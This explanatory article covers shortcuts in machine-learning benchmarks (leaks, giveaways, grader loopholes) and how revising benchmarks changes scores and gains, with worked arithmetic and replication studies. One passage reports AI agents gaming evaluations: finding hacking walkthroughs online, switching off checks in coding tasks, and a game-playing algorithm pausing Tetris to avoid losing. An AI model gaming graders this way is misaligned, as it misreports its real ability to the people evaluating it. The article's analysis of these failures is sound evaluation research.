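# Do benchmark revisions that remove shortcuts show that earlier gains in machine learning were overstated?

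## What is a shortcut in a benchmark, and how is it removed?

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. The items may be photographs to sort into categories, exam questions for a language model, or broken programs for an AI agent to repair. Most of the evidence for progress in the field consists of benchmark scores, and a new method counts as an advance when it beats older ones on a respected benchmark. Sometimes researchers discover that a method can use a shortcut to score well without the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. For example, test answers may have leaked into the training data, or the wrong options may look different from the right ones. Researchers then repair the benchmark and score the methods again, and the scores usually fall. How much of the earlier progress remains depends on the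 fault, the repair, and what people had claimed.

### Training set, test set and score

A machine learning method produces a program, the model, from examples instead of from hand-written rules. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) explains benchmarks using MNIST, where the task is to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. A *split* divides the images into a *training set* and a *test set*. The method learns from the training set, where each image comes with its correct answer. The model's *score* is the share of test images it gets right. A public leaderboard orders the models by score, which gives a *ranking*. A *baseline* is a simple or older method that new methods have to beat.

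A method's *level* is its score on a benchmark, and its *gain* is the difference between that score and the score of an older method or a baseline. If an old method gets 82% of the items right and a new one gets 94%, the levels are 82 and 94 and the gain is 12 points. Gains mattered from the start, because the US defence research agency DARPA adopted the benchmark format in the late 1980s to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress.

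Test items are kept out of training because a model could get a perfect score on its training examples just by storing them with their answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that make a held-out score a fair estimate of performance on new items. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, the items must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. With *n* items and a true accuracy of *p*, the typical chance error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about one point for a model that is right 90% of the time on 1,000 items. The formula assumes that the items are independent, so a thousand scans of a hundred people can't be counted as 1,000 items.

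### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature of a benchmark that lets a method score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose researchers want a program that can identify which of two kinds of tumour a new patient has. They have 1,000 brain scans, ten from each of 100 patients, and fifty patients have each kind of tumour. They shuffle the scans and put 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. About 90 of the 100 patients then have scans in both sets.

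When scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a program with no knowledge of tumours can label nearly every test scan correctly. It copies the label of the most similar training scan, which is nearly always another picture of the same head. If the researchers had put 80 patients in the training set and the other 20 in the test set, the program would have matched each scan to a different patient's and done little better than chance. A program like this is a *shortcut-only baseline*, a simple method that can use only the shortcut, and its score measures how well the shortcut works on its own. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) compared the two kinds of split on real scans, and its four networks scored 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when patients could appear in both sets.

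Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, do not count the overlap as a fault when the claim itself concerns data with the same overlap. If the hospital wanted to follow up only those same hundred patients, shuffling the scans would be a reasonable test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" for a range of failures that had looked unrelated. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did well on test pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the stars and moons moved. A random split cannot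 expose a rule like this, because the training and test sets share the same regularities. The paper uses "shortcut" for the rule the network learns and "shortcut opportunity" for the pattern in the data. The distinction matters because a benchmark can contain such a pattern for years without any particular method having used it.

### Leaks, giveaways and loopholes

A *leak* is a shortcut in which information about the test answers is available during training or testing. The overlapping patients are one. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, who plant leaks on purpose to see whether AI agents exploit them, write the mechanism as an equation. The number to predict for a sample from source *e* (a user, say, or a device) is

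*y* = *β*·*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

Here *x* stands for the measured features of the sample, and *β*·*x* is the part of the answer that a method can learn from them. The offset *b*ₑ is specific to the source and does not depend on the features. If the training set also contains samples from that source, a method can estimate the offset by averaging their answers, and the test error shrinks towards the noise. For a new source, a method cannot estimate the offset and can only use *β*·*x*.

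Leaks can also occur when a test item has a near-copy in the training set, or when people repeatedly submit to the same test set and keep whatever scores best, until they have fitted its particular answers. Kapoor and Narayanan also count as leaks variables that give the outcome away, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 affected papers from 30 fields as of their May 2024 update.

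A leak can raise some methods' scores more than others' and so distort comparisons between them. In *Which Leakage Types Matter*, Roth (2026) put copies of test rows into the training data of a large collection of tabular datasets. With 10% duplication, the rise in score relative to its spread across datasets was three times as large for decision trees, which can memorise single rows, as for naive Bayes, a much simpler method.

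A *giveaway* is a clue to the answer in the wording of the test items, so it can exist without any contact between training and test data. If a quiz author makes the correct options longer because true statements need more qualification, someone who hasn't read the question can beat guessing by picking the longest option. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports a giveaway in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions. In the two-option version, right and wrong answers differ in negation, hedging and length, and a simple classifier with six such surface features can exploit the difference.

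A *loophole* is a flaw in the test environment or the grader. Loopholes became a pressing problem with AI agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser, while a program checks the result. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes "solution contamination", where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Its examples include models that found walkthroughs of hacking exercises online and models that switched off the checks in coding tasks. The walkthroughs also count as leaks under the definition above, but they are treated as loopholes here because the fix has to be made in the environment, not the data. Loopholes are older than language models. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris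 to avoid losing.

Some faults in benchmarks are not shortcuts. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, corrected 27 of the 300 reference answers in a tax benchmark, and the scores of all three models they tested went up. A *revised benchmark* is any later version that removes a shortcut or another fault, and its scores are not necessarily lower.

### Five ways to revise a benchmark

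The repairs differ in what they leave untouched, and this decides how much work it takes to get comparable scores for the old methods.

| Revision | Training set | Test set | Retrain the methods? | Collect new answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the affected test items | Same | Fewer items | No | No, rescore the saved ones |
| Re-split all the data | New | New | Yes | Yes |
| Filter the training set against a fixed test set | Smaller | Same | Yes | Yes |
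| Rewrite items or options | Same, or rewritten too | Rewritten | Only if the training items change | Yes |
| Close the loophole | Same | Same tasks, repaired environment or grader | No | Usually |

Dropping items is the easiest method, since anyone with the saved result for each item can recompute the scores at once. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) drops flagged tasks from published results on five benchmarks. Average scores rose on all five, by about 13 points in the largest case, so the models had scored lower on the flagged tasks than on the rest. The remaining items are a different population from the original test, so Xiao and Cai ask for the counts both before and after the exclusion.

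Dropping test items also leaves the training set unchanged, so any leak that the search missed remains. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) removed 460 test scans that had near-copies in the training set of a public brain-scan benchmark, and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on average. However, 95.5% of the test scans they could trace came from patients who also had scans in the training set, and removing near-copies does not fix that leak.

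To *re-split* is to divide the data again, for example by patient instead of by scan in the invented hospital. Every method must then be retrained from scratch, because scans that an old model learned from may now be test items. This requires finding or rewriting the code for each method, which is one reason re-evaluations often cover only a few. The training and test sets both change, so a drop in score can have more than one cause. Li and Oluwadare kept the number of scans and the mix of tumours in each part the same across their two splits, but they still don't attribute the difference in score entirely to patient identity.

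Filtering keeps the test set unchanged and removes overlapping items from the training set. The methods then train on less data, which can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. To control for this, researchers use *matched random removal*, deleting as many training items at random as the filter removed. Filtering also removes only the overlap that its search finds, and Prasad and colleagues point out that a search for identical text misses paraphrases of test items.

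The problem is harder with large language models because outsiders do not know the training data and cannot afford to train the model again. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, proposes instead giving each model the same brief further training on data from the task before the test. This does not undo the earlier exposure, but it evens out the models' preparation, which is what a comparison needs.

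Researchers can use rewritten items in two ways. They can test the old models on the new wording without retraining, to see whether those models depended on the giveaway. If the benchmark has a training set with the same giveaway, they can also remove it there and retrain, to see whether the method can learn the task without it. A model may fail the first test even if its method passes the second.

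Closing a loophole doesn't require retraining models, but it does require checking that the fix hasn't broken the task. The procedure in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) starts with the smallest change that blocks the loophole. The researchers then replay earlier attempts to confirm that the exploits now fail and the honest solutions still get full credit, and finally they rerun the models. If only the grader was at fault, regrading the old submissions would be quicker than rerunning the models, but it can be unfair to a model that used the loophole and might have solved the task properly if it had been closed.

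### What "overstated" can mean

In the hospital example, suppose an older network scored 82 on the shuffled scans and a newer one scored 94. If someone then re-splits the data by patient and says the earlier results were overstated, they could be making any of three criticisms.

The original scores were too high. With the shortcut removed, the networks score 72% and 84%. A doctor who expected the newer network to be 94% accurate on new patients was wrong by ten points, which may matter a great deal in a clinic. But the newer network is still 12 points ahead, so the claim that it was an improvement holds.

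The reported gain over older methods was overstated. The networks now score 78 and 82, so the lead has shrunk from 12 points to 4. Two thirds of the reported progress came from the overlap between patients. In a worse case, the older method would score higher.

**The gain was real but people credited it to the wrong ability.** The newer network keeps its 12-point lead on patients who were not in any training set. But one kind of tumour mostly affects older people, and the newer network estimates age from the rest of the brain. Its predictions for new patients at this hospital are better, and every number in the paper is correct, but the network is not better at recognising tumours. Its lead would disappear in a clinic where both tumours occur at the same ages. Splitting by patient cannot reveal this, because the link between age and tumour also holds among the new patients.

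Freiesleben and Zezulka's account of benchmarks explains how the last case can arise. A test score can be used to infer how a model will do on more data of the same kind. Inferring how well the model does the task in general requires further conditions, among them that the benchmark captures the essential aspects of the task. The first inference holds for the newer network, but the second does not.

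Testing these complaints also requires different evidence. Rescoring a single method on the old and new versions can indicate whether its score was too high, provided that the revision did not also make the test harder. Testing whether a gain was overstated requires scoring at least two methods on both versions. To test whether a model has the claimed ability, researchers have to remove the relevant part of the input, because scores on the full input are not enough. Geirhos and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, in which a model answered questions about a film without being shown the film.

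## What does arithmetic allow us to conclude when every score falls?

The easiest revision to analyse is one where researchers delete the test items that contain the shortcut and leave the trained models as they are. Let *w* be the share of shortcut items in the old test, *a* a method's accuracy on those items, and *b* its accuracy on the rest. The old score is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the number of items of each kind:

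old score = *w*·*a* + (1 − *w*)·*b*

Once the shortcut items are gone, the score is simply *b*, and the drop is the difference:

drop = *w*·*a* + (1 − *w*)·*b* − *b* = *w*(*a* − *b*)

Every method is scored on the same test, so *w* is the same for all of them. Scores therefore fall by the same amount exactly when *a* − *b* is the same for every method, even if *a* and *b* themselves differ between methods. If the drops differ, the gain changes by the difference between them. For example, if the newer method loses 15 points and the older one 11, the gain shrinks by 4 points.

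### One shortcut, three outcomes

Suppose 40% of the items contain the shortcut, so *w* = 0.4. A method that correctly answers 80% of the shortcut items and 50% of the others scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62. The table compares an older and a newer method in three invented cases.

| Older method (*a* / *b*) | Newer method (*a* / *b*) | Old scores | Revised scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 50 | 90 / 60 | 62 and 72 | 50 and 60 | 10, then 10 |
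| 80 / 50 | 95 / 50 | 62 and 68 | 50 and 50 | 6, then 0 |
| 95 / 50 | 95 / 60 | 68 and 74 | 50 and 60 | 6, then 10 |

In the top row, both methods score 30 points higher on the shortcut items than on the rest, so both lose 12 points when those items are removed and the gain stays at 10. In the middle row, the newer method is better only on the shortcut items, so its lead of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points disappears with them. In the bottom row, both methods get 95% of the shortcut items right, so the real difference of 10 points on the other items adds only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points to the old gain, and the shortcut hides some of the progress. The old scores alone cannot distinguish the middle row from the bottom one, since the gain is 6 points in both.

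In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 test questions from Open Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. They found that 32.5% repeated a training question in the same or slightly different words. BART, a model that answers from memory, scored 26.5% on the whole test, and Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up Wikipedia articles first, scored 51.4%. On the repeated questions they were close, at 67.6% and 71.3%. These figures imply that BART gets about 7% of the other questions right and Fusion-in-Decoder about 42%, so deleting the repeats would lower both scores but widen the gap from 25 points to about 35.

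Lewis and colleagues also tested two shortcut-only baselines, which find the most similar training question and return its answer. The one that compares words scored 22.2%, and the one that compares numerical representations of the questions scored 26.7%. Most of this 4.5-point difference came from the repeated questions, and without them it would fall to about one point.

A shortcut can also make two methods look equal. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) tested programs that assign a product code to a line of purchasing text. Gupta founded a company that sells such software, but the benchmark uses public records from two US states. Government offices buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split about three in five test lines had matching text in the training set. On Washington State's Amazon purchases, a lookup program that copies the code of the most similar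 training line scored 87.5%, and DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 87.1%. The lookup program did better than DistilBERT on repeated text (95.9% to 92.5%) and worse on new text (73.9% to 78.5%), and these differences nearly cancelled out in the overall scores.

### How many items to remove, and what to do with them

The value of *w* depends on what researchers count as a shortcut item. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of the test images had near-copies in the training set, whereas Recht, Roelofs and colleagues counted about 8% in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). In Open Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test questions repeat a training question, but 63.6% have an answer that also occurs in the training set.

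If we know *w*, the share of test items that contain the shortcut, we can calculate the largest drop that deleting them could cause. No method can score above 100% on those items, so a method with an old score of *S* can lose at most *w*(100 − *S*)/(1 − *w*) points. For a CIFAR-10 classifier at 93%, with *w* = 0.08, the limit is 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues found that such classifiers lost about 8 points on newly collected images, so near-copies of training images in the test set could not be the main reason for that drop.

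Some researchers keep the shortcut items and mark them wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models, which are language models before any further training as assistants. When given one test question, some of the models also wrote out other questions and answers from the same test, none of which were in their input. Each model got zero for every item it had recited. The drop is therefore *w*·*a*, with a separate *w* for each model, and a model loses points even on items it would have solved without having memorized them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, fell from 85.2 to 68.6 on average over 20 benchmarks, and from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

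ERNIE recited 80.1% of the test in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and counting those items as wrong cut its score from 91.2 to 17.2. Only the other 19.9% could still earn points, so it solved about 86% of the problems it had not recited. Deleting the recited items would have lowered its score by about 5 points instead of 74. Neither 17% nor 86% is a good estimate of its ability at maths. The 17% assumes that it could not have solved any problem it recited. The 86% may be too high, because the search counted only complete matches of question and answer, so the model may have trained on many of the remaining problems too.

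### What equal drops leave open

Take again the two methods that fall from 62 and 72 to 50 and 60. Both did 30 points better on the shortcut items, perhaps because they used the shortcut, or perhaps because those items were easier anyway. Let *e* be the accuracy that a method would have had on the same items without the shortcut. Then

*a* − *b* = (*a* − *e*) + (*e* − *b*)

where *a* − *e* is the help from the shortcut and *e* − *b* is how much easier the items are. For the older method, if *e* is 50, the shortcut accounts for all 30 points, and if *e* is 80, the method never used it. The scores are the same in both cases. Lewis and colleagues expected some of this in their own data, because common answers such as countries and public figures are rarer among the questions that do not overlap with the training set.

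The difference *a* − *b* can even be negative. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, looks for shortcuts by having three language models answer without seeing the question. Accuracy was slightly lower on the items it flagged than on the rest. Accuracy was much higher on the items that models could answer from the options alone, as expected, because a model that gets an item right without the question will probably also get it right with the question. How researchers choose the shortcut items can therefore largely determine the sign of *a* − *b* in advance.

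An uneven drop in scores doesn't prove that any classifier used a shortcut. Recht and colleagues describe a test that mixes easy and hard images, where every classifier's error rate on the hard images is a fixed multiple of its error rate on the easy ones. Suppose the multiple is two. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the easy images then has 60% on the hard ones, and a classifier with 90% has 80%. If 40% of the images are easy and a revision removes them, the weaker classifier drops from 68% to 60% and the stronger one from 84% to 80%. The gain grows from 16 points to 20, even though the test contained no shortcut.

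Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide a drop in scores on a new test set into the effects of tuning to the old test, changes in the items, and chance. They concede that a constant drop does not rule out tuning, which might account for a similar drop in every model. Separating the causes requires further controls, such as removing a matched random set of items.

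The remaining gain may also rest on another shortcut. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) revised a benchmark of questions about photographs because models could often guess the answer from the question alone. For many of the questions, it added a similar photograph with a different answer. Three models trained on the old data lost between 6.1 and 6.8 points on the new test, and a baseline that never saw a photograph lost 6.8. All three models kept their lead over the baseline, so the benefit of using the photographs stayed about the same. But the baseline still got 41.4% right, compared with 24.0% for always giving the most common answer. Much of the shortcut therefore remained, and a later model could gain points by exploiting it better.

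### Points, errors and odds

So far, a "uniform" drop has meant that every score falls by the same number of points, but the gain can still shrink or grow when measured on other scales. When the older method scores 62 and the newer one 72 on the original benchmark, the newer one makes 26% fewer errors (28 per hundred items instead of 38). On the revised version they score 50 and 60, and the reduction in errors shrinks to 20% (40 instead of 50), but the relative increase in score grows from 16% to 20%.

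Researchers have used several of these scales. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) divides each drop by the original score, so a fall from 80 to 75 counts as 6.25% and a fall from 60 to 55 as 8.33%. This makes the stronger model look more robust, but comparing error rates can make it look less robust. In the CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues, one classifier fell from 96.6% to 89.8% and an older, less accurate design fell from 93.6% to 85.3%. The first lost fewer points, but its error rate tripled, while the older design's rose by a factor of 2.3.

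*Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) uses the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, because a one-point gain in accuracy means something different at 50% than at 99%. Going from 50% to 51% hardly changes the odds, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them. In the invented example, the newer method's odds are 1.58 times the older one's before the revision and 1.5 times after it, so the gain shrinks a little by this measure.

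The scale can also matter because the same increase in difficulty can lower classifiers' accuracy by different numbers of points. For their ImageNet results, Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer follows the cumulative normal curve of skill minus difficulty. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount for everyone, each classifier moves the same distance along the curve, but its drop in points depends on where it started. A shift of half a unit takes a classifier from 50% to 31%, one at 84% to 69%, and one at 98% to 93%. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, but it is a good reason not to read a small drop at the top of the leaderboard as evidence that the best method avoided the shortcut.

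*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls a difference between two effects "removable" if some change of scale makes it disappear, and Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn psychologists that such differences can appear or disappear depending on scaling decisions. A reversal is not removable. If the newer method scores below the older one on the revised benchmark, it does so in points, errors and odds alike. A gain that vanishes, as in the pair that ends at 50 and 50, also vanishes on all three scales. Conclusions about changes in the size of a gain are less secure because they can depend on the scale. In the bottom row of the table, the gain grows from 6 points to 10, but the newer method's reduction in errors grows only from 19% to 20%.

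### Floors and ceilings

Random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions, so weak models have little to lose. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced each correct answer in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with "None of the other answers". Llama-2-7B fell from 40% to 29% and DeepSeek-R1-70B from 72% to 60%. These drops are almost equal in points, but Llama lost 11 of its 15 points above guessing, while DeepSeek lost 12 of its 47. As a share of the original score, Llama's drop was the third smallest in the comparison, smaller than GPT-4o's, mostly because Llama started so low.

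To correct for guessing, Sánchez Salido and colleagues also report a measure called Cohen's kappa. With *M* options, it is

kappa = (accuracy − 1/*M*) / (1 − 1/*M*)

so guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Llama's accuracies correspond to 0.20 and 0.05. Chance is not a hard floor, though. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, far below guessing. Exam questions often include an option like "none of the others" and it is seldom right, so a model that has learned this pattern will avoid the option.

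A revision can also change the score that random guessing earns. Suppose half the items have two options and half have four. A guesser gets 37.5% on average. If the researchers delete the two-option items, the guesser gets 25%, a drop of 12.5 points even though guessing involves no ability. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, corrects for guessing on each question separately. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer on a question with *K* options earns −1/(*K* − 1), so a guesser averages zero on any mixture of questions.

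A ceiling on scores compresses the differences between methods, as when both invented methods got 95% of the shortcut items. The ceiling can also be well below 100%. In California's purchase records, Gupta found that 47.6% of the lines had a text that also appeared with a different product code. A program that sees only the text can do no better than give each text its most frequent code, which would be right 79.4% of the time. In the Washington data the limit is 98.4%. A score of 75% would therefore be close to the best possible in California but poor in Washington. A revision that adds or removes ambiguous items will shift every method's score for reasons unrelated to skill.

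### Why the formula fails after retraining

The formula assumes that *b* stays the same, but methods retrained on a new split or a filtered training set have a new *b*.

Gupta's California data let us compare the formula with an actual retraining. After the random split, DistilBERT had seen the text of 58.2% of the test lines. It got 54.0% of those right and 29.6% of the others, which gives its overall score of 43.8% (0.582 × 54.0 + 0.418 × 29.6). Deleting the repeated lines from the test set would leave 29.6%, a drop of 14 points. Gupta instead re-split the data so that all lines with the same text were on one side, and retrained the model, which scored 40.4%, a drop of 3.4 points. Both 29.6% and 40.4% are accuracies on unseen text, but they come from different training and test sets. Gupta points out that the new training set is more varied, which helps, and that near-copies and shared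 brand names remain. The new test set also includes frequently bought items that the random split nearly always put in both parts.

How far scores fall depends on both the content and the size of the training set. *Making the V in VQA Matter* retrained its three models on the revised data. With a training set of about the original size, the models recovered 1.6 to 1.9 of the points they had lost. With the full set, about twice as large, they gained another 2.4 to 3.1. The best model's score fell from 60.4% to 54.2% when only the test changed, then rose to 59.1% after retraining on the full set. Its drop was therefore about 6 points with the original training data and about 1 point with the full revised set.

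Retraining can also help when the only change is that the clues are removed. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, predicted the outcomes of UK employment tribunal claims from summaries of the judgments, which contain clues such as the phrase "claimant failed to". Their model scored 62.3 on a measure that averages performance over the possible outcomes. It scored 60.9 when they removed 200 such phrases from the test texts only, and 61.6 when they also removed them from the training texts and retrained. With 1,128 test claims, the typical chance error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so these differences are suggestive at best.

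More training data does not help every method equally. In the photograph benchmark, doubling the revised training set added 3.1 points to the best model and 1.5 to the baseline that received no photographs. A filter that shrinks the training set will probably also lower some methods' scores more than others', even if none of them had used the shortcut.

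## Can every score fall while the gains stay real?

To judge a drop in scores after researchers remove a shortcut, it helps to know what happens when they rebuild a benchmark without removing anything. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in 2018 and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, in 2019. Researchers had tuned their classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether the published scores were still meaningful. They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could and tested existing classifiers on the new images. Every classifier scored lower, most of them by a lot, but their ranking hardly changed.

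### Building the same test twice

CIFAR-10 is a labelled selection from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures gathered from search engines using roughly 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 picture, because the pictures in its ten categories are less typical than the category names suggest. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". They kept the 25 most common keywords in each category, which cover over 95% of the dataset. One author did the job of the original student annotators and picked about 9,000 candidates. A second author reviewed these and removed the unclear ones. The team then drew about 2,000 of the remaining images for the new set, matching the original mix of keywords. They discarded any image with a near-copy in CIFAR-10 and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

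For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed a given category, such as goldfish. The share of workers who tick a picture is its *selection frequency*, and a high value means people find the object easy to recognise. At least ten workers saw each picture. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure the selection frequencies of the old test and choose ten new images per category with the same spread of frequencies.

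The table shows three classifiers on each benchmark, from an early or simple one to the best at the time.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
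| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Every classifier's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equated the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress, using a more lenient score that counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the classifier's five guesses. The best classifier fell from 96% to 90% on that score, which puts it between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competition winners.

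The gains did not shrink with the levels. When Recht and colleagues plotted new scores against old ones, the points lay close to a straight line on both benchmarks:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

One point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and one point on the old ImageNet test to about 1.1 on the new one. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet on ImageNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Some improvements that had looked trivial were larger on the new tests. Cutout, a training trick that blanks out part of each training image, added 0.12 points to one network on the old CIFAR-10 test and about 1.5 on the new one, though 1.5 points is only 30 images out of 2,000. A few models near the top of the ImageNet ranking swapped places. PNASNet moved from first to third, though its score matched the new leader's to the first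 decimal.

However, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet shrank when measured in errors instead of accuracy points. PNASNet made 61% fewer errors than AlexNet on the old ImageNet test and 50% fewer on the new one.

### Three possible causes of the drop

Recht and colleagues write their division of a drop into tuning, changed items and chance as an equation. Call the old test *S* and the new one *S′*. Let *D* be the population of images that the original procedure could have produced, and *D′* the population for the new procedure. Then for any classifier

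acc(*S*) − acc(*S′*) = [acc(*S*) − acc(*D*)] + [acc(*D*) − acc(*D′*)] + [acc(*D′*) − acc(*S′*)]

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the part of the old score that comes from tuning to those particular test images. The second is the *distribution gap*, which is positive if the new procedure yields harder images. The third is the sampling error, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap. It is the effect of which images happened to end up in the new test. The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel, so what remains is to find out how big each part is.

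Sampling error is easy to rule out. With 10,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval only two.

The other two parts can't be separated for a single classifier, but they should produce different patterns across many. Suppose a research group tries twenty settings and publishes the one with the best test score. Part of its advantage is luck on those test images. The next group tries twenty variations on that setting and again keeps the best. The luck accumulates, so it should make up more of the score for later classifiers. If an early classifier scored 75 with one point of luck and a later one scored 80 with four, they would score 74 and 76 on new images of the same difficulty, and the lead would shrink from 5 points to 2. On a plot of new scores against old ones, the line would have a slope below 1 or flatten towards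 the top.

Recht and colleagues found instead that the more accurate classifiers tended to lose fewer points. They conclude that tuning is an unlikely explanation for the drop, and they suggest two reasons why years of it did so little harm. Researchers may build only on results that clearly beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test images. Or the usual training methods may produce such similar classifiers that picking the luckiest gains little. The experiments did not favour either reason.

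That leaves the distribution gap, for which they have direct evidence. They assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, preferring pictures with higher selection frequencies. Compared with the old test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the old frequencies, fell by 3.2 on a set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had ticked, and rose by 2.1 on the most-ticked pictures. All three sets had correct labels. The 14-point gap between the highest and lowest results is about as large as the spread among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. A score of 83% on ImageNet therefore depends on how the pictures were chosen as well as on the classifier.

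### Why the new images were harder than they looked

Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies so that the new images would be no harder to recognise than the old. By their own measurements, the new images were slightly clearer, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020).

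Because only a few workers judge each picture, the number of ticks it gets is a noisy measure of its clarity. A picture that 60% of all workers would tick can easily get eight ticks out of ten, and so can one that 90% would tick. The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter for clarity, so an original with eight ticks is often a very clear picture that happened to get fewer ticks than expected. The Flickr candidates had passed no such filter, so a candidate with eight ticks is often a mediocre picture that got more than expected. If researchers match the two groups by number of ticks, the new images will therefore be less clear on average.

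Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These match the rigged coins so far, and only more flips can tell them apart. Likewise, the comparison of 73% with 71% could not have revealed the problem, because it relied on the same readings used to select the images.

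In a simplified model, they calculate how far the matching misses. With *n* workers per picture, the new set is a mixture in which

share that resembles ImageNet = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

and the rest resembles the unfiltered Flickr pool. The constant *k* depends on how selection frequencies are spread in the two sources. In their illustration it is 4, so with ten workers about 29% of the new set would resemble the unfiltered pool, and with forty workers about 9%. More workers shrink the error but never remove it.

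Engstrom and colleagues then measured the real images again, with 40 workers per picture and old and new images in the same grids. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the workers were paid more and had to have a good record. But the new images, which had been 2 points ahead in 2019, were now about 5 behind. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with five workers per picture instead of ten. Using fewer workers makes the readings noisier, which should make the new set harder, and the drop in accuracy did grow from 12 points to 14.

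The last step was to estimate how the classifiers would have scored if the new images had been as clear as the old ones. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker readings cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the bias remained because even 40 readings are noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one reading at a time, brought the drop to 4.6. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies and the noise around them gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. So about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the new images being less clear.

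The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. The finding that gains on ImageNet were larger on the new test therefore does not hold up well, but a point gained on the old test still corresponds to about a point on the new one.

Tuning may explain part of the remaining 3.6 points, but Engstrom and colleagues name other possible causes. Some workers select images more readily than others, whatever the picture, and the paper's model does not account for this. Workers' standards may also have shifted over the years. All the images passed the later workers' standards, but only the old ones had also passed the original workers' standards.

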